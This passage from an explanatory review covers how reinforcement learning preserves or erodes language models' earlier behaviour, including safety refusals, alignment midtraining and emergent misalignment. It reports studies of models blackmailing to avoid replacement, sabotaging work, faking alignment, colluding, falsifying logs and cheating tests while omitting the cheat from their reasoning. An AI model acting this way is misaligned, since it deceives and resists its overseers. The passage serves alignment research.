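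The proof assumes a well-behaved set of policies, which neural networks don't generally provide. It also assumes that each round fits the filtered answers almost completely, whereas real training takes small gradient steps. To see the difference, suppose a policy has two correct answers, A and B, with starting probabilities of 60% and 20%, and one wrong answer, C, with 20%. The perfect policy closest to this starting point gives A 75% and B 25%. But in small steps along the exact gradient of accuracy, each correct answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so A's score at first rises three times as fast as B's. When the policy reaches 99% accuracy, A has about 90% and B about 9%.

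This policy is still close to the original model. Its KL divergence is about 0.27, compared with 0.22 for the closest perfect policy and 1.61 for one that always answers B. But the less common correct answer has lost more than half its probability. Reinforcement learning without a penalty can therefore stay near the original model and still lose some of its variety, as in the unpenalized *ReToolSQL* run.

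### Training on fresh answers

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. The SFT examples were correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The reinforcement learning runs in the table used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. The table shows the percentage points gained on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, which included two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

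| Model and training task | Gain, SFT | Loss, SFT | Gain, reinforcement learning | Loss, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
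| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In a separate test of general conversation, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on the puzzles. After reinforcement learning on them it was 42.0%.

Chen and colleagues then repeated reinforcement learning with β = 0. Gains and losses were similar to those with the penalty, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. The larger Llama model had also lost the most on that task when trained with the penalty. In the other five rows, the loss was within half a point of zero, and it stayed there without the penalty.

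They attribute this retention to *on-policy data*, meaning answers sampled from the model in its current state. The main evidence comes from varying how recently the model wrote the answers. In one version of SFT, the initial model wrote five answers to each question, and the researchers trained it on the correct ones. Llama-3.2-1B still lost 34.6 points on other tasks when it learned general knowledge this way, compared with 0.3 points under reinforcement learning. When the model wrote new answers at the start of every pass through the questions, there was little or no forgetting, and accuracy on the new task was comparable to ordinary SFT or better.

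The failure with the initial model's own answers is surprising given the ParityMNIST results. Keeping only a model's correct answers gives samples from the perfect policy closest to that model, and training on this kind of data beat reinforcement learning on ParityMNIST. Yet Llama's KL divergence from its original policy reached 39.3, compared with 4.1 under reinforcement learning. Evidently a model can train on data from a nearby policy and still end up far from its original policy.

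This is probably because a few stored answers represent the whole distribution poorly. Suppose a model outputs "Hello" 90% of the time and "Good morning" 10% of the time, and trains on fresh samples of its own output. Each "Hello" raises the score for "Hello" by an amount proportional to 0.1, and each "Good morning" lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.9. These changes cancel on average, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9, so only a difference in reward moves the model consistently in one direction. But if the stored answers are all "Hello", every pass over them pushes the model further towards "Hello".

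### A model with two modes

Chen and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the difference, which is puzzling because the two training objectives suggest that reinforcement learning should forget more. SFT minimizes forward KL to the ideal policy, while reinforcement learning with a penalty minimizes reverse KL, which penalizes dropped responses less.

The policy in this case was a single bell curve that started over the old behavior and had to cover a new one. By the time its overlap with the new behavior had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old had fallen by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL.

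The result changed when the policy had two bell curves, or modes. The larger mode held 75% of the probability and sat close to the old behavior, while the smaller held 25% and had to move three units to reach the new behavior. Forward KL stretched the smaller mode and took probability from the larger one, which reduced the overlap with the old behavior by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the smaller mode and left the larger one almost untouched. When the smaller mode had to move four to six units, though, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting. A language model that already does many things presumably resembles the two-mode policy more closely.

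This model describes reinforcement learning with a penalty better than reinforcement learning without one. It equates reinforcement learning with reverse KL by using the formula for the optimum under a penalty, which contains the initial policy and is undefined at β = 0. In the simulation, three quarters of the target is also the old behavior, so the objective rewards keeping it. The experiments with β = 0 are stronger evidence about training without an anchor.

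### How well distance predicts forgetting

The link between KL and forgetting looked weaker in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the correlation was 0.52 across two small models, three training methods and three tasks. Squaring that for a rough comparison with the R² values above gives 0.27.

Much of the weakness in the correlation comes from pooling the tasks. KL divergences reached 1,255 on the arithmetic puzzles but never exceeded 49 on general knowledge, although the amounts of forgetting were similar. When the same 18 results are split by task, the correlation is about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two. These figures are rough, with only six results per task, and they mostly reflect reinforcement learning's lower divergence and lower forgetting compared with SFT. Comparing SFT on the model's own answers with SFT on the larger model's answers is a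 harder test, and in four of those six comparisons the version with the higher KL divergence showed less forgetting.

A small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), using a different measure of distance between models' outputs, similarly suggests that models can drift almost equally far but forget different amounts. A model trained with aggressive SFT drifted 0.01093 and retained 83% of its earlier performance, while a student that learned from it by on-policy distillation drifted 0.01092 and retained 95%. A model trained with reinforcement learning drifted about as far and forgot very little, but it also learned little, with accuracy on grade-school mathematics rising only from 44.8% to 47.2%.

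Measuring distance on the new task has a more basic limit, which is that two models can behave alike on mathematics problems and differently on harmful requests. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that forgetting on an old task is bounded by the KL divergence on text from that task, and notes that a KL penalty on the current task can prevent forgetting only if the two kinds of data are close enough. The curve in *RL's Razor* works without old data because, in those experiments, change on the new task happened to track change elsewhere. The paper leaves open why it did.

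There is some evidence, at least for safety, that models lose trained behavior as they move away from the starting model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned chat models on grade-school mathematics with many different settings. Scores for safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. The scores fell less in larger models, whereas *RL's Razor* found the same trade-off under SFT at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

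### A rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute the effect to which questions update the model. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy averaged 10.4 points below each task's best score under SFT and 2.3 points below under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

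GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the reward produces no update. SFT always pushes the model towards the given answer, however unlikely the model was to produce it. Lai and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning therefore avoids the questions that would force the most disruptive changes.

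Both rival research groups tested simpler algorithms that don't score each answer against a group of other answers. In *RL's Razor*, a version trained only on the model's fresh correct answers retained old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers written by other models behaved like SFT. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm, also forgot little, although they learned less. These results count against the idea that GRPO's scoring or its use of wrong answers protects old skills. They are weaker evidence about selective updates, because a question that the model never answers correctly produces no reward signal under the simpler algorithms either.

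SFT on the initial model's correct answers is a better test. It also skips every question the model can't yet answer, and it still caused severe forgetting. One of Lai and colleagues' own experiments also fits their account poorly. Before training on each task, they removed the questions that the model failed on every attempt. Forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although those questions should have been producing few updates anyway. In a shorter test on two tasks, training on the remaining questions did cause less forgetting than training on a random selection of the same size, 0.3 points against 0.8. Each result comes from a single run.

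Their comparison with SFT has another weakness, since reinforcement learning used a learning rate ten times lower, which may have reduced forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) distilled stronger models into weaker ones while separately varying which model generated the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. The learning rate governed forgetting, and whether the student generated its own text was not necessarily central. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a lower learning rate also reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. So a low learning rate can explain part of the gap in some studies, but it isn't enough for SFT to match reinforcement learning's trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting.

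Lai and colleagues also ran GRPO without its penalty, which had a β of 0.01. Average accuracy over the seven tasks was 59.5% without the penalty and 60.0% with it. But training without the penalty became unstable on the last three tasks, and they restarted it several times from the previous task's checkpoint until it succeeded, so the 59.5% reflects only the successful attempts.

The penalty also made a difference outside the seven tasks, on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image. When the model reasoned before answering, training with the penalty raised its score from 86.6 to 88.5, while training without it lowered the score to 74.2. When the model answered directly, training without the penalty raised the score from 82.2 to 87.6. The model could evidently still tell which objects were present, but its reasoning now led it to wrong answers. Testing only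 the trained tasks, or only direct answers, would have made the penalty seem unnecessary.

### On-policy training that still forgets

Plain reinforcement learning in NetHack was also on-policy, yet the agent's score collapsed. The language models probably fared better because they could already answer some of the new questions correctly, so they could earn rewards without changing much. The two-mode simulation fits this explanation, since training with reverse KL caused forgetting there once the new behavior was far enough away.

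Results for robot models are mixed. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), large robot models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning with little forgetting and no special protection for old skills. But on-policy reinforcement learning was only one of several necessary ingredients, and removing any of them caused catastrophic forgetting. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that reinforcement learning on all of a robot model's weights can cause substantial forgetting, while LoRA can reduce it.

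Training on a model's own fresh answers can also move it far from its original policy if the training signal points to a distant target. In on-policy self-distillation, a model writes an answer and then learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra information, such as feedback on the attempt. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that matching this teacher moves the model further from its original policy than necessary for the same success rate, except when the teacher's probabilities equal those of the closest policy with that success rate. A right-or-wrong reward lets the model keep its own wording for a correct answer, but a teacher that grades every token also trains the model toward the teacher's wording, which can move it further from its original policy.

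### Refusals and checkable rewards

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, ask whether refusals survive reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They treat each response as following one of a limited number of patterns. Each pattern has a fixed probability of earning the reward, g, and a fixed probability of being safe, s. At the optimum under a penalty, each pattern's original probability gets multiplied by w = exp(g/β) and divided by the average of w. The new safety rate is therefore the average of s·w divided by the average of w. Since the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, the change in safety is

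$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}$$

If safe and unsafe patterns are equally likely to earn the reward, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. In the refusal example, complying earns the reward, so safety falls. At β = 0.2, w is 148 for complying and 1 for refusing, with an average of 2.47. The covariance is −1.46, so safety changes by −1.46/2.47, or −59 percentage points, which leaves 40% refusals. Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case bound that doesn't need independence, but here the bound is 593 points, which is too loose to rule out any change.

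They assume that reward and safety are independent and don't measure the covariance. Training on mathematics can change a model's responses to harmful requests through the shared weights, just as SFT on harmless data does. This can happen even though the training data contains no harmful requests and the objective therefore favors no particular response to them. The assumption can look obviously true for mathematics because a harmful request has no numerical answer to check, so every response to it would earn the same reward.

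It is less plausible that reward and safety are independent when the reward applies to risky requests. If a coding assistant is rewarded whenever its program runs, it gets no reward for refusing to write malware. Independence also fails if the model can get the reward by cheating. One could check for independence before training by sampling many responses from the original model to risky requests, scoring each for reward and safety, and computing the covariance.

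Cho and colleagues did measure harmfulness before and after training. Averaged over all their models and five sets of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. Results varied widely around these averages, as the largest set (1,000 requests from the BeaverTails collection) shows.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | After |
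|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
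| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |

Much of the overall improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that rarely refused to begin with. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, harmful answers rose by 5.8 points, well beyond the standard error of about one point on each figure, though its rates on the four smaller sets hardly changed. Independence predicts no change, so the large fall in the mathematics model departs from the theory as much as the rise in the chat model does.

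Reinforcement learning did much less damage than SFT, but it also taught the 32-billion-parameter model much less. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 16.7% after reinforcement learning, and to 60.0% and 53.3% in the two SFT versions. *RL's Razor* makes a fairer comparison, at equal skill on the new task, but it didn't test refusals. Cho and colleagues' runs included a KL penalty, although its β was at most 0.001.

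### Limits that move with the model

A model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began, which gives developers of reasoning models a practical reason to drop the KL penalty. ByteDance's DAPO training recipe (2025) leaves it out for this reason. NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) and *Scaling Up RL* keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference policy. Many algorithms also limit how far a single update can move the model from its previous version, whether or not they use a penalty.

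A limit on each step doesn't limit the total. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a policy shaped like a bell curve of fixed width. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their centers. If every step moves the center by v in the same direction, the divergence per step is v²/2. After K steps, the center has moved by Kv, so the divergence from the start is

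$$\frac{(Kv)^2}{2}=K^2\cdot\frac{v^2}{2}$$

If each of 100 steps has a divergence of 0.01 and they all go in the same direction, the total divergence from the start is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, because divergence grows with the square of distance. If the steps go in unrelated directions, the squared distances add up, so the total is about 1 on average. A reward that keeps favoring the same change produces the larger total.

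Language models don't follow this formula exactly. For small changes in the weights, the divergence also grows with the square of the distance, as in Springer and colleagues' approximation, but it can level off as the weights move further. In the refusal example it can't exceed 4.6, and at that limit the model has stopped refusing altogether.

Resetting the reference has a similar effect on the optimum. In the refusal example with β = 1, compliance is 2.7% after one round but 99.6% after ten, even though the penalty is equally strong in every round.

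If the reward does not depend on refusal, the formula predicts no change in refusal after any number of resets. In a real network, though, a reset can make accidental damage permanent. Suppose that training on mathematics lowers refusals from 99% to 95% through the shared weights. A penalty computed on harmful requests with the original reference would keep pulling the rate back towards 99%. If the developer then replaces the reference with the current model, the same penalty holds the rate at 95%, and any further damage lowers it from that level.

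*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes making the penalty depend on whether an answer is correct, as an alternative to dropping the penalty, resetting it, or holding the whole output distribution in place. The researchers report a good balance between learning and retention at several model sizes. Developers who reset the reference can still keep a copy of the original model and measure the divergence from it on requests that call for the behavior they want to preserve. This won't stop the drift, but it will show the total, which the distance to the latest snapshot does not.

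## Alignment training that comes before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning tends to produce a model close to the one it starts from, partly because the model learns from answers it generates during training. Developers can therefore try to influence the result by choosing a better starting model. One way is to add documents to a model's early training that describe how AI systems behave or the principles they should follow. Later training continues without these documents, and if it includes a KL penalty, the reference model is also a product of the early training. Most experiments on this approach give models identical later training, then compare those that saw the documents with those that did not.

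### Documents about well-behaved AI

The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on such text may learn to predict that AI assistants behave this way, and then behave this way itself when acting as an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. A model is *misaligned* to the extent that it acts against its developers' intentions, for example by lying to them or resisting shutdown.

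The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The training for each used 500 billion tokens of general text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. One model got ordinary text, and another got text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI acts well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

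The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before they had any training as assistants.

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
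| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI helped far more than removing discussion of AI, and it helped just as much on scenarios the documents did not cover, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. But all the questions had the same format and dealt with similar dangers. A commenter on a forum post about *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect came from the questions' similarity to the documents.

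Tice and colleagues then trained all four models as assistants in the same way, using SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Both stages included safety examples. When the test included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

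The documents about badly behaved AI had no such lasting effect. After the same later training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

Training on good documents can also come late in pretraining. In one version, the researchers added about 500 million tokens of these documents in the last 1% of the model's training before SFT. After SFT and DPO, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen about ten times as many such tokens throughout its training before SFT. The documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

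These experiments didn't include reinforcement learning. They also measured a small model's choice between two actions, which may not predict what a more capable model does when it can act on its own.

### Reasoning training without safety training

In March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues tested the same kind of documents in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They used a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One run trained it on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, or about 340 million tokens. A second used the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped this stage.

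All three versions then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because that training could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The three versions ended up with similar general ability.

After reinforcement learning, the version trained on good documents still did best on the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, and the version trained on bad documents still did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on scenarios that the documents did not cover.

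Seven chat tests resembled the documents less. They included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT use, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. On five of the seven, good and bad documents led to similar scores. Good documents led to better behavior in the blackmail scenario, but bad documents led to better behavior on a benchmark about difficult trade-offs affecting human well-being. Both versions trained on documents did at least as well as the version trained without them on every chat test.

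The most distant tests were agentic: the model had to carry out tasks, not just answer questions. In some tests it could break rules secretly, and in others it was given programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. The three versions did not differ significantly on average across these tests. The version trained on good documents did best on the tests for collusion with other AI agents and for falsifying logs, but worst on a test that involved verifying long documents.

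OpenAI has no firm explanation for why bad documents sometimes led to better behavior. One hypothesis is that both kinds of document draw attention to the ways AI can go wrong, which helps the model learn good behavior during reinforcement learning. This would also fit the reversal that Tice and colleagues saw after SFT and DPO. But the documents may have taught the model to recognize tests, so it scored better without behaving better elsewhere. The comparison run also had no extra text, so it can't show whether the subject of the documents mattered.

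The lack of an average difference on agentic tests could mean that the documents never affected behavior on such tasks, or that reinforcement learning removed an initial effect. The final scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, even though the rewards were unrelated to safety, so the versions could also have become more alike by improving. OpenAI adds that 340 million tokens may be too few, that it tried only one kind of document, and that training even earlier might have a more lasting effect.

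### Principles, stories and a supportive reward

Anthropic turned to early training after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that this training didn't cover agentic situations well, so in those situations the models relied on what they had learned about AI in pretraining. In one sabotage scenario, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name.

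The researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and principles it wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories was written specifically about blackmail. After a short round of SFT on general conversations, the best version blackmailed in 19% of trials, compared with 65% for a model not trained on the documents or stories.

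Kutasov and colleagues tested whether such gains survive reinforcement learning by preparing four versions of a smaller Claude model. One received only general SFT, and another was trained on the constitution documents before the same SFT. The other two were also trained on the documents, but one's SFT focused on harmlessness and the other's on questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning in settings that rewarded harmless behavior. The versions with early training kept their advantage on the agentic scenarios, on questions about the constitution and on a broader automated assessment.

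The apparent contradiction with OpenAI's result may come from the later training, which was very different. OpenAI rewarded correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, while Anthropic rewarded the kind of behavior that the documents had encouraged. In the game experiments, too, skills learned from a teacher lasted after the teacher was removed when they continued to earn reward. Anthropic's experiment shows that a model with a better start stays ahead while the others improve, but not that the disposition would survive a long period of training that didn't reward it.

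The content of the documents may explain the difference. The constitution documents explain why Claude should act in certain ways and describe the character the model will later play, whereas the documents in OpenAI's test mostly show AI systems in general making particular choices. The distance between the early training and the test doesn't explain the difference well, because blackmail was about as far from Anthropic's documents as from OpenAI's, and the good documents reduced it in both studies. No experiment has tested both sets of documents on the same model with the same reinforcement learning afterward.

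A near-perfect score after training on scenarios close to the test is weak evidence that a disposition will carry over to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misaligned behavior to about 1% with 85 million tokens of SFT on scenarios much like those in the test. They achieved the same improvement with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, and the model trained on this advice also did better on the broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios close to the test, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios.

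### When the later examples fit more than one motive

Early training can also influence what a model learns from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. After identical fine-tuning on the cheese preferences, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

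Li and colleagues then trained models on documents about self-preservation and the reasons for accepting replacement. Combined with SFT on ordinary conversations, these documents reduced misaligned behavior in agentic tests from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the SFT alone reduced it nearly as much. But when SFT included written reasoning and up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. Its rate of misaligned behavior was close to zero either way, so the test could not show whether the documents still helped. None of these runs included reinforcement learning.

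In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which such early training fails. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns that never mentions price. They trained others on documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches lead to the same choice.

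When the researchers tested GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on assignments where the approaches differ, the early documents largely determined its behavior. Models first trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those first trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2%, with examples favoring the opposite approach. Charter-following fell to 13%, and choosing the cheapest crew fell to 46%.

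Both charter models could still recall the charter and endorsed it about equally often in conversation, so a chat test would have missed the change. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) similarly reports that, after early attempts at mid-training, Gemini 3 Flash could name the traits it was supposed to have but didn't reliably show them. Better documents later improved behavior on most of the distant tests, but these experiments used SFT rather than reinforcement learning.

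Baines and colleagues also replaced SFT on the ambiguous assignments with reinforcement learning, using Gemma-4-26B, which can reason in writing before it answers. After SFT, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points compared with a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and models with and without the documents all chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's choice. With written reasoning, the documents gave a moderate advantage at first, which shrank slightly over 256 steps of reinforcement learning.

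This is an exception, since reinforcement learning usually preserves more of a model's earlier behavior than SFT does. Both approaches led to the same crew in every training example, so the reward would have favored them equally if the model had applied both perfectly. But comparing prices is easier than working through the charter, so attempts based on price may have earned the reward more often. The model's written reasoning is consistent with this. The model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

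The experiment has important limits. Most of its conditions used a single random seed. For the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers trained a base model on the documents and then added the resulting weight changes to a finished chat model, which developers would not normally do. The charter is also unrelated to anything else the model has learned, so it may be easier to override than a broader disposition such as honesty.

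Early training had less effect on rules that the later examples never demonstrated. In another version, all the training examples favored the charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air complied with the remaining two 53% of the time if it had read the documents and 19% of the time if it had not. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues used general descriptions of these two clauses instead of documents that showed dispatchers applying them. In a separate test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on four of its rules made models less likely to follow four others that they had learned only from documents.

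### When reinforcement learning rewards cheating

A reward can also favor bad behavior directly, and the effects can spread to other behavior. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehavior that results from training on a narrow kind of bad behavior. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after fine-tuning chat models to write insecure code. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* recounts that the models also gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved, although the code examples were about neither.

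MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar under reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model on documents that described ways to pass a program's tests without solving the problem, then rewarded it on real programming tasks where these tricks worked. After learning to cheat, the model also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned.

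Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then restored good behavior on chat-like tests, but misbehavior persisted on agentic tasks. More varied safety training was effective. These results match what Kutasov and colleagues concluded about Claude 4, whose safety training also consisted mainly of chats. Averaging the two kinds of test would have understated the misbehavior that remained on agentic tasks, where the model could do the most harm.

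Cheating spreads to other misbehavior less consistently in open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models. After training on roughly 70,000 documents about cheating, both Olmo models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Misalignment in the Olmo runs averaged between 5.7% and 12.8%. Much of it came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate was between 15% and 65%. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned in a comparison run where cheating was impossible, so cheating may not explain all of its increase.

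Golechha and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in runs where the prompt described the tricks but told the model not to use them. Most models learned to cheat whether β was 0, 0.005 or 0.02. The strongest penalty made the larger Olmo model cheat more often without mentioning it in its written reasoning. This may be because the reasoning contains many more tokens than the cheat, so most of the penalty falls on changes to the reasoning. The model can then reduce the penalty by reasoning as it did before and changing only the final program. An anchor could therefore preserve the appearance of the old behavior and make its loss harder to notice.

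Early training might limit how far such misbehavior spreads. Tice and colleagues found that their general documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents written to prepare the model for this specific problem. These introduced a new marker and explained that AI systems may misbehave when it is present, as part of safety research, but behave normally otherwise. They then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the marker in every prompt, and tested it without the marker.

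The model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The method also reduced misalignment when the later training was reinforcement learning. However, it didn't work reliably on models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back some of the misbehavior even without the marker. Instructing the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning, and dropping that instruction afterward, worked at least as well.

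Reinforcement learning can itself be the early stage whose effects later training may undo. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution in conversations. They then fine-tuned both this model and one that had not yet had reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how much each model's scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

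| Test | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The fine-tuning made both models much worse at medical answers, as intended, but the damage spread much less in the model with reinforcement learning. The comparison can't show that the beneficial traits were responsible, because a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's behavior harder to change. Elsewhere in the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues used a model with the same amount of standard reinforcement learning and no special training on traits. Fine-tuning that model on the same bad advice would separate the two explanations.

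## Restoring an assistant with its own earlier version

Anchors and early training are both meant to keep a model from losing earlier behavior. A developer who has kept a copy of the original model can also repair the loss afterward, using the copy as the teacher. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes an AI company doing this while building an assistant with knowledge of the company's internal documents.

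The company trained Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, on the documents. One test, IF-eval, measured how well the model followed instructions, and another consisted of questions about the documents.

| Model | Instruction following | Company knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 85% | 18% |
| Trained on documents only | 45% | 43% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 79% | 36% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation from the original | 83% | 41% |

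The chat data served as an anchor. It paired requests from Tulu 3, a public collection, with answers written by the original Qwen3-8B. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved chat ability less well. No proportion of chat data kept the instruction-following score at 85%, and the score fell during training with every mix.

To repair the assistant, Thinking Machines used the original model as a teacher on the Tulu 3 requests, without any company documents. The assistant regained four of the six points it had lost. But the repair started from the 70/30 model, so it doesn't show whether the same method could reverse the 40-point fall that followed training on documents alone. Thinking Machines suggest alternating between training on new data and repair, but the experiment ended after one repair, so it didn't test how long the recovered behavior would last.

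The assistant's score on company knowledge rose by five points during the repair, although the teacher had never been trained on the company's documents. Perhaps the assistant had already learned these facts and became better at answering questions about them.

### How the earlier version teaches

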